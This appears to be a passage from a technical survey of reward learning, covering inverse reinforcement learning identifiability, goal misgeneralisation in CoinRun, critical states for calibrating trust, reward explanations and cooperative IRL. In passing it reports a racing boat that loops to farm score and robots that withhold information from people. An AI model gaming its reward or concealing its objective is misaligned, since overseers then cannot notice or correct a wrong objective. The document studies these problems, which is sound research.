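*Potential-based shaping* of the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged. It gives every square a number, called its potential. Each move then earns its old reward, plus the potential of the square the robot enters, minus the potential of the square it leaves. If a square's potential is minus its distance from the destination, a step towards the destination earns 0 instead of −1, and a step away earns −2. Over a whole trip, the potentials of the squares in between cancel out, so every route gains the same 6. The direct route now earns −3 and the detour −2, so the robot still takes the detour. Yet someone reading the new function might think that the robot's designers didn't care about distance and wanted to discourage moving backwards.

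In general, shaping replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Any change to the reward function other than scaling and shaping can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

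A theorem from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows why an exact observer can never rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π holds the probabilities of reaching each state by following the policy, and P_a holds those for taking action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that the robot never gains by taking another action once and then returning to its policy. If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

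An observer who assumes the robot sometimes makes mistakes can find evidence against a zero reward. Under that reward, the robot is equally likely to go round the mud or cross it on every trip, but under the true penalty of 3 for mud, each of its actual choices in A and B has a probability of 0.73. After ten trips, the evidence favours the true penalty by about 45 to 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what an observer cannot learn about rewards from different kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. The policy of a perfect agent shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. Trajectories reveal even less, because they leave the rewards of unvisited states almost unconstrained. An agent that makes random mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one,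 because the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. If the observer knows how error-prone the agent is, they can also detect scaling, because doubling the rewards would make mistakes rarer. They still cannot detect shaping, or shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep the average the same.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) partly credits econometricians writing in 2002 with the finding that behaviour determines rewards only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces, which can include continuous positions and movements.

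### When the environment changes

An observer who only wants to predict the robot can ignore differences between reward functions that never affect its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues count evidence as sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence also lead to the same answer for that purpose. By this standard, someone predicting the robot's route doesn't need to know how its reward has been scaled or shaped.

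Other reward functions predict the same behaviour only in the environments the observer has seen. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. That square may be the only one with a reward, or a second square, y, may carry a smaller reward that affects only the agent's choice between equally short paths. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, and watching the agent in more mazes can resolve it. A maze with different walls shows that y does carry a reward, and another shows that the agent will go to y if it is within four steps and x is at least eleven steps away.

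A change in how actions turn out can separate reward functions too. Suppose a path is so slippery that the robot falls into a puddle half the time it uses it, and that the alternative route costs one extra step. Three robots have different rewards for using the path:

| Reward if it falls | Reward if it stays dry | Average when it falls half the time | Average when it falls one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
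| −4 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −4 | −2 | −3.6 |

When the path is slippery, all three robots take the alternative route, whose extra step carries a penalty of only 1. After workers resurface the path so that the robots rarely fall, the first robot uses it, but the other two still avoid it.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, then for any set of average rewards, some reward function fits all the behaviour in the first environment and gives those averages wherever the effects of actions differ in the new one. The observer therefore has no guarantee about how the robot will behave in the new environment. In practice, a person would dismiss the third robot's reward function as absurd because it penalises staying dry. But that judgement comes from their prior, and it doesn't rule out either of the first two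 reward functions, which are both sensible.

Watching the robot in more varied environments narrows the possibilities. Amin and Singh first considered an experimenter who can decide where every action leads:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Pair up the winners and repeat, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in a similar way.
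2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst.
3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 60% chance of leading to the best state, the reward is 0.6 on a scale from the worst state (0) to the best (1).

Each experiment can test many states at once, so about twenty experiments would be enough to find the rewards of a hundred states to within 1%. The remaining ambiguity is only representational, unless the agent's reward is the same in every state.

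No experimenter has that much control over a real road, so Amin and Singh also studied one who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried many single mazes with many settings of a standard IRL method, and even the best combination misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, half the full range. Several mazes, chosen greedily to eliminate as many reward functions as possible, were effective at identifying the rewards.

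The observer doesn't always have to identify the reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the earlier environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no table is a weighted combination of the others. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers settings where agents respond to one another. Instead of recovering the exact rewards, it looks for rewards that lead to approximately the same best responses. Watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even these approximate rewards.

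### Separating the objective from competence

So far the observer has assumed that the robot is good at earning reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

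Two descriptions fit the delivery robot's behaviour. In the first, it loses 1 for each step and 3 for each mud square, and always takes the best route. In the second, it *earns* 1 for each step and 3 for each mud square, and always takes the worst route. On the six-step trip, the second description gives the muddy route a total of 9 and the detour a total of 8, so a planner that minimises reward takes the detour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged in every environment, so watching the robot in more environments can't show which description is right.

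If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might produce the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the fully rational and fully anti-rational descriptions are about equally simple. Some useless descriptions are among the simplest, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and has a planner that looks only one action ahead.

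They also argue that any description of a person that people would find reasonable must be much more complicated, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, but they prove the results about the reversed and useless descriptions. Those proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

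An observer can rule out a perfectly anti-rational robot by assuming only that the robot earns more reward than it would by acting at random. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, and that this is why people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. But they argue that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. With a robot, the observer may also have other information, because the engineers who wrote the planner can explain how it works.

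Ordinary assumptions about rationality help less with working out the size of a penalty. Suppose the true penalty for mud is 5, but the planner never finds a detour of more than two extra steps. The robot goes round the mud in A and crosses it in B, just as a perfect planner would with a penalty of 3. An observer who assumes competence will conclude that the penalty is 3. Allowing for random slips doesn't help, because this robot makes the same mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which repeated mistakes of this kind misled inference that assumed noisy rationality.

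How much the error matters depends on what the observer wants to know. The rational and anti-rational descriptions always give the same predictions, so someone who only wants to anticipate the robot could use either. The short-sighted robot is more of a problem, because if an update lets it plan further ahead, it will start going round the mud in B and surprise the observer, even though its objective hasn't changed. Someone who gives the inferred reward function to a better planner will have the penalty for mud wrong.

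### A feature the observer hasn't considered

An observer can also be wrong about which features matter. Suppose a solar-powered delivery robot loses 1 point for each step, 1 for each mud square and 5 for each square in the shade. The mud in A is in the sun, so the robot crosses it instead of taking two extra steps. The mud in B is in the shade, where the robot would lose 6 points by crossing, so it takes four extra steps instead.

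The observer hasn't thought of shade. As before, they think the penalty for a mud square is 1, 3 or 5, and they allow for slips.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of crossing in A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Probability of going round in B | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Belief after one trip of each kind | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.245 |
| Belief after five trips of each kind | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

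After ten trips, the observer is 95% sure that the penalty is 3. But a robot with that penalty should have gone round in A and crossed in B, so this hypothesis predicts the wrong route on all ten trips. It still ends up the most probable because each of the other hypotheses fits half the trips very badly. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, and dividing by the total removes any sign of how poorly they all fit. More trips of the same kind would make the observer even more confident.

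An exact observer would have eliminated all three candidates after two trips and known that something was wrong. An observer who allows for slips can get the same warning by checking how well the candidates fit the choices before dividing to make the probabilities sum to one. The ten choices are nearly 500 times more likely under a coin toss on each trip than under a penalty of 3. Lee and colleagues' particle filter uses a similar check to decide when to reset. But the observer can't learn from such a check which feature is missing.

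Sometimes a robot's behaviour gives no warning that an observer has inferred the wrong objective. If all the mud is in the shade, a robot that loses 1 point for mud and 2 for shade behaves exactly like one that loses 3 for mud. The observer's predictions will be good until the robot encounters mud in the sun. The observer's presence could be a hidden feature of this kind, since an observer is present in every demonstration.

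Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a misspecified model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover this case, because they assumed that the observer has the right model of how the behaviour came about. A teacher who knows the robot's features can name them, or show mud and shade separately, but an observer working alone has to guess what to vary.

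### Trained agents and the moved coin

Designers who train an agent with rewards face a similar problem when two features always occur together. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

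Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, and someone watching the agent in those levels could not have told which objective it had. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to unidentifiability in IRL.

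Moving the coin ruled out one objective but did not fully identify the other. The agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right, and it took further experiments to favour moving right. The agent also missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence.

Greater variety in training makes the mistake less likely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite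 a large region.

Later work tried other remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent generalised correctly after it kept learning in the test levels without reward information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that it helps to choose training environments adversarially, so that the agent has to keep its worst-case regret low. This method can find revealing levels without anyone listing the possible wrong goals, but only if some of the available levels separate the coin from the end of the level.

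A trained agent may also have no simple reward function to find. As Armstrong and Mindermann's example shows, every policy fits some reward function, because the function can just reward whatever the policy does. That function only records the behaviour and can't predict anything new. It is more useful to test whether a short description, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicts the rest. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation similarly requires that an agent pursuing some reward explprains the behaviour better than a fixed rule of action does. Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of their CoinRun agent, one choosing actions and the other estimating future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single answer to what such an agent has learned to pursue.

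Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a short description works. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others had one goal followed by another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

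They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that a larger difference in scores made the agent more likely to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to rank objects consistently, so this is good evidence that simple goals can describe trained agents in unfamiliar environments. But the study only covered choices between two objects in a toy maze, and didn't test whether the agents made consistent trade-offs between several features, as a car has to.

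The agents' goals also depended on their training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. Someone who watches an agent only in its latest task could therefore miss objectives left over from an earlier one. Brown and Young consider this especially relevant to advanced AI systems, which developers usually train in several stages.

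Knowing how an agent was trained doesn't yet let us reliably infer its objective. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it favoured colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young built a model that accurately predicts their own agents' preferences from the sequence of training tasks. For AI systems in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective objective from its training would be an important advance, but has yet to be developed.

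## Transparency, prediction and trust

People who call a robot transparent may mean that its users know its reward weights, can predict what it will do in new situations, feel they understand it, or trust it to the right degree. Any one of these can be true of a user without the other three.

Lee's *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations* describes a simulated racing boat that was trained to maximise the game's score. The boat went round in loops hitting the same reward targets instead of finishing the race quickly. Its trainers had not predicted this, even though they knew the reward function.

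People can also predict a robot's behaviour without knowing the weights in its objective. If mud and shade always occur together, someone who thinks the delivery robot loses 3 points for mud will predict every route correctly, even if it really loses 1 for mud and 2 for shade. They may still regard their predictions as guesses. They may also rely on the robot too much, because its routes don't show that its wheels stick in deep mud.

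A neighbour who has watched the robot take the shortest path during a dry week may feel sure they understand it, and be wrong as soon as it rains. The closed-loop teaching study found the opposite mismatch: people's predictions improved, but their feeling of understanding did not. As for trust, a safety driver whose colleagues have told her to take the wheel whenever it snows may rely on the car as much as she should without knowing its weights, having any idea what it would do in snow, or feeling that she understands it.

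### Critical states

The driving experiment tested whether people could predict a car's behaviour. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted people to know when to rely on a robot controlled by a neural network. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle, and she can't check what it would do in every situation.

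In most states, the choice of action hardly matters. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but a car behind a vehicle that brakes hard has to slow down at once. States where the choice of action matters a great deal are *critical states*. Huang and colleagues propose showing people what the robot does in the states that are critical under its own policy.

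They give two definitions. The first uses the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. A state s is critical if

H(π(·|s)) < t

where π(·|s) gives the probability of each action and t is a threshold. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers one or a few actions. The other definition uses Q(s, a), the total future reward that the robot expects after taking action a in state s. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

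max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The entropy definition requires a policy that acts randomly when little is at stake. Standard training often produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical. The researchers therefore used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. They still found the value definition more reliable, because a policy can earn that bonus through quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at some limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without affecting the car.

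To find critical states for a driving policy, the researchers ran it for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. Many of these were near-duplicates, so they grouped them into ten clusters by how the neural network represented them and showed people the most critical state from each.

A person who sees these ten scenes can compare them with her own idea of what is critical. The robot might treat a harmless scene as critical, take the wrong action in a dangerous one, or fail to treat a red light as critical. Any of these is a reason not to use it. If she does use it under supervision, she should take control in states that she considers critical but the robot apparently doesn't.

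### Can people tell a good policy from a bad one?

The first user study tested whether people notice such errors. It used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, and assigned 72 people to six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, each set containing at most one error. The sixth was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

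A wrong action greatly reduced people's trust in the policy and their willingness to use it (p < .0001 for both). A missing critical state or an unnecessary one had no significant effect on either. This is a problem for the method because a missing state should prompt a supervisor to take over. A missing state is also hard to spot. The set that lacked one contained a single correct example, and people could reasonably have assumed that the robot would handle other shots just as well. The reverse error was also common, as nearly half of those who had seen the robot play correctly in a critical state still chose to take over in a similar one.

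The second study used two driving policies and 60 people. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 time steps for A and once per 640 for B, partly because the cars could only steer and some crashes were unavoidable. But B failed in a few simple traffic scenes that A could handle. One group saw each policy's ten critical states, another saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw what each policy did in random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in new scenes.

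People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = .001), while the other two groups' choices did not differ significantly between the two. The critical-states group also rated A as more trustworthy than B, but not significantly.

The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The analysis pooled each person's answers about seven critical scenes and treated them as largely independent, although someone with a low opinion of B would probably give seven similar answers. It also covered only one pair of policies. People who had seen critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so they relied more on B too. They ranked the policies correctly, but this doesn't show that they distrusted B enough or would have taken over in the scenes where it fails.

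Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well, at least in training, but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people shouldn't trust it, because it probably hasn't properly learned the task and will fail in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agent, which did well until the coin moved, shows that this kind of failure is possible. But critical states can also seem senseless because the person missed a real danger, or because the robot's estimates of future reward are wrong even though its actions are right. The CoinRun agent's estimates and actions also diverged. Strange critical states are therefore a good reason to test a policy in more scenes like them, but a weaker reason to reject it.

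### High stakes and informative choices

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, also picks out important moments, but measures importance differently. According to Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, it looks for states with the largest gap between the best action and the worst, and it also takes account of how varied the states are. An example with invented values for five actions shows how this differs from comparing the best action with the average:

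| Situation | Values of the five actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road with a barrier on one side | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6.4 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the barrier first because one action there is disastrous, but under the value definition of critical states the braking car would come first because most actions there are bad.

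Neither method models what the observer believes, so both can choose scenes that teach nothing about the robot's trade-offs. Suppose the delivery robot, which loses 3 points per mud square and 1 per step, can avoid six mud squares by taking two extra steps. Going round saves it 16 points, so both methods would rate this choice as important. But the robot would also go round if it lost 1 or 5 points per mud square, so an observer trying to tell whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 5 learns nothing. In environments A and B from the mud example, the better route wins by only 1 point, yet an exact observer who sees the robot in both can identify the penalty. Close choices are often the most informative about reward weights, because a robot with slightly different weights would have chosen differently.

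Someone deciding whether to let the robot out in a swamp may still learn more from the six mud squares. She needs to know that it won't drive into mud, but she doesn't need to know the exact penalty. A teacher could also let people ask for what they want to see. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which people did best, and were happiest, with a mixture of demonstrations they had requested and ones the system had chosen.

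### Stating the reward function

Telling people the reward function seems to be the simplest way to teach it to them. "Mud loses 3 points and each step loses 1" is shorter than any set of demonstrations, and it's enough to work out the robot's route on a small grid. The driving experiment's weights would be less helpful to a passenger, because the features are on different scales, so the weights can't be compared directly.

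Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of reward functions into two families. *Feature-space* explanations describe the features and weights. They can list all of them, list only the most important, or combine several into a broader concept (an abstraction). *Policy-space* explanations show behaviour. They include whole trajectories, summaries of important states, and breakdowns of an action's expected future reward by source, such as speed or safety.

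They also proposed four ways to test what a person has understood:

- Ask the person to describe in their own words how the robot decides.
- Give them a list of possible features, and ask which ones the robot uses and how much each matters.
- Show them several trajectories and ask which is best.
- Ask them to produce the best trajectory themselves.

The score on the first two tests is the overlap between the person's answer and the robot's reward function, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two combined. Suppose the reward function has two features, mud and steps, and mud matters more. That makes three items, the two features and their ranking. A person who answers that the robot considers mud and shade, and that mud matters more than shade, also lists three items. The two lists contain five different items and share only mud, so the score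 is 0.2.

The score for the fourth test is 1 minus the ratio of the person's regret to the best possible reward. This works only if the best possible reward is positive. On the delivery robot's six-step trip, the best route earns −8 and the muddy one −9, so someone who chose the muddy route would score 1.125, higher than the 1 they would get for choosing the best route.

Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space explanations, which describe the reward directly, to work better in simple domains, and policy-space explanations, which show behaviour, to work better in complex ones. They then compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), using reward functions with different numbers of features. People understood less and found the task more demanding as the number of features grew. Contrary to their expectation,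 direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions were the next most effective type of explanation. They also reduced workload and got better ratings from participants when there were many features, whereas full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload.

The choice of test can influence such a result. In the 2021 plan, half of the overall score came from questions about features and weights, which someone who has just read the weights can answer from memory. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports a statistical analysis of the four measures that found two separate components. *Feature alignment* is how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and *policy alignment* is how closely the behaviour they would choose matches the robot's. This supports treating knowing the weights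 and predicting the robot's behaviour as different achievements, and it means that a combined score can hide the fact that only one has improved.

Two kinds of explanation together can also help people more than either alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues, tested two displays on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One highlighted the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. The other used bars to show what types of future reward the agent expected from each action. Only people who had both displays understood the agent significantly better than people who had neither. The bars show reasons for a choice but not what on the screen prompted it, which may be why people needed both.

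A similar argument supports presenting weights with demonstrations, which show the behaviour the weights produce. Lee's thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), compared demonstrations with direct explanations of the reward and concluded that the best teaching method probably depends on the domain. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) studied the two together.

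The evidence so far favours stating the reward function when it has a few features that people can name and the task is easy to plan. Abstractions help when there are many features, provided that they suit the task and the user. Showing behaviour is better when the features have no clear meaning to people, as is common with neural networks, or when it is too hard to work out what the weights imply. Supervisors will also have to judge the robot's behaviour as it happens.

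### Contrasting two trajectories

Some learned reward functions are neural networks, so there is no list of feature weights to show a user. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing part of a trajectory next to an alternative that starts in the same state, along with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to that lane.

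The method searches for alternative trajectories that score well on six criteria. The rewards of the two trajectories in a pair should differ clearly, but the trajectories should be similar, so that the reason for the difference is easy to find. Each pair should add something to the earlier ones and start from a critical state. The alternative should be plausible behaviour for an agent with that reward function, and both trajectories should be short.

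The researchers tested the method on a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. They first learned a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations. They then trained a second neural network, as a stand-in for a person, on 800 contrasting pairs and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. The network learned much more from pairs found by the search than from random pairs, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60, which accounts for only 36% of the variation.

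No one has yet tested whether people would learn from such pairs. The network that stood in for a person received 46 ready-made features, such as the average distance from an object, which a person would have to notice. Short trajectories made little difference to the network, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people may need them because they can consider only a few features at once.

Showing people a robot's rewards can also mislead them. With the shaped version of the delivery robot's reward function, comparing a step towards the destination with a step away would suggest a special penalty for moving backwards, although the shaping does not change the robot's behaviour. Comparing trajectories of equal length that end in the same place avoids this problem.

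### When teams do better with an opaque robot

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) found that teams can earn more reward when the robot withholds information, whereas all the methods above assume that people are better off knowing more about a robot. In the experiments, the person and the robot have the same reward function and both know it, but the person doesn't know the robot's *type*, which is how capable it is. When building a tower, for instance, a capable robot arm can pick up any block, while a "confused" one can pick up only the small blocks. A robot is transparent if it acts in ways that reveal its type, and opaque if it doesn't.

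Sagheb and colleagues calculate the robot's best behaviour from the value of each combination of a state s and the person's belief b about the robot's type:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σᵢ b(θᵢ) V(sᵢ′, bᵢ′)

Here r(s) is the team's immediate reward, b(θᵢ) is the probability the person assigns to type θᵢ, and sᵢ′ and bᵢ′ are the state and belief that follow if the robot is of that type. The maximum is over the actions of the person and of each type of robot. The formula includes no separate reward for informing the person, so information has value only if it helps the team get more reward before the task ends.

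In the simplest example, the team has five moves along a line that runs from 0 to 2. Ending at 0 earns 1 point and ending at 2 earns 2 points. The person can move the team 0.2 in either direction on each turn. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only add 0.1 to the left. The team starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. In the calculated solution, both types of robot move left every time, so the team collects 1 point and the person can't tell which type they had.

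The result depends on how quickly the person learns. If they could recognise the robot's type from a single move, they could begin by moving right. With a capable robot, the team would then be at 0.9 and could reach 2 with its four remaining moves. With a confused one, it would be at 0.7 and could get back to 0. The average reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is better than the certain 1. This fits the researchers' simulations, in which opacity was the best choice more often when people learned slowly or the task was short.

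They then tested short tasks with real people. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time, and earned significantly more with opaque partners. In a laboratory study, 13 people each built eight towers with a robot arm. They identified the transparent robot's type 75% of the time and the opaque robot's type 48% of the time, which is about chance. They again earned more with the opaque robot (p < .001). People did not clearly prefer either kind of partner in either study.

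The scoring explains much of the difference. Each tower had six blocks, which the person and the robot added in turn. A matching pair earned 0.5 and a mismatched pair lost 0.5, so a mismatch left the team 1 point worse off than a match. Each tall block added only 0.1. Even with a capable robot, building the whole tower from tall blocks instead of small ones would gain 0.6, so finding out the robot's type wasn't worth a single mismatch. The opaque robot was easy to match because it chose the same block whatever its type, while the transparent robot's choice depended on a type that the person didn't yet know.

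The opaque robot concealed its capability but was probably more predictable than the transparent one. For someone who only needs to coordinate with a robot for a minute, predictability may be the more useful kind of transparency. The comparison also favoured the opaque robot by design, because its only aim was the team's reward, which was the study's measure of both robots, while the transparent robot gave up some of that reward to earn a bonus for revealing its type.

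Everyone in the experiments knew the reward function from the start, so the results don't show that robots should hide their objectives. The robot's type also changed at random from one tower to the next, so what people learned about it was no use once a tower was finished. A factory worker who uses the same arm every day could use that knowledge for months, and could ask for a repair if the arm turned out to be the confused kind.

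Team reward is a reasonable measure when everyone agrees on the task, mistakes do little harm and the person only has to decide their next move, but it is a poor one when the person must also be able to object to the robot's objective. Someone who would object doesn't share the robot's reward function, so they may object to behaviour that scores highly on it. A robot that reveals information only to raise its score also has no reason to reveal that the score is wrong. A study of this case would need to measure whether people noticed the problem and stopped the robot in time, even if stopping it lowered the team's reward.

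## Showing people what a robot has learned so that they can correct it

When a person teaches a robot her objective by demonstration, she usually can't see what it has inferred, so she may keep demonstrating what it has already learned instead of what it still needs to learn. If the robot acts on its current estimate of the objective while she watches, she can see what is wrong and choose her next demonstration to correct it.

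Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and doesn't think much about how close the cup comes to a laptop. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably near the laptop. It couldn't tell from her demonstrations whether she didn't mind the cup being near the laptop or had forgotten about it.

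Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that tilting the cup matters and, separately, a 50% chance that passing close to the laptop matters. Each demonstration with a level cup is ten times as likely if tilting matters as if it doesn't, so after three of them the robot is 99.9% sure that tilting matters. The routes in these demonstrations happen to stay clear of the laptop, so the probability that passing close to it matters is still 50%. A fourth demonstration of the same kind would make the robot 99.99% sure about tilting and teach it nothing about the laptop.

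The robot now has to get past the laptop. Going round it loses 3 points, and passing close loses either nothing or 4 points. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the robot expects to lose 2 points by passing close and takes that route. The teacher sees this and demonstrates the longer route. By the exponential rule from the mud example, she would go round 73% of the time if passing close lost 4 points, but only 5% of the time if it lost nothing. The robot therefore becomes 94% sure that the laptop matters. Its expected penalty for passing close rises to about 3.8 points, so it goes round from then on.

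### Why the best demonstration may not be the best performance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled teaching and learning as a single game, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both know the prior over possible reward functions, and each sees what the other does. Together they try to maximise the expected total of

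γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

over all time steps t. Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, θ is the human's reward weights and γ is the discount factor. The human has a reason to teach, because a better-informed robot will earn her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn. The robot doesn't take on her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get some without wanting any itself.

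In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If the robot assumes that she is simply making whatever is worth most to her, her choice has the following consequences:

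| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her own items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Robot's average estimate of θ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is worth more in the first round, but it leads the robot to overestimate her preference for staples. Making one of each loses her 0.02 in the first round and gains her 4.10 in the second. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

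Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to teach it which areas are valuable. The simulated teacher chose the trajectory τ that maximised

θᵀφ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward from the demonstration. The second is a penalty for any difference between the demonstration's features and the average features the robot would expect if the weights were θ. The constant η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative.

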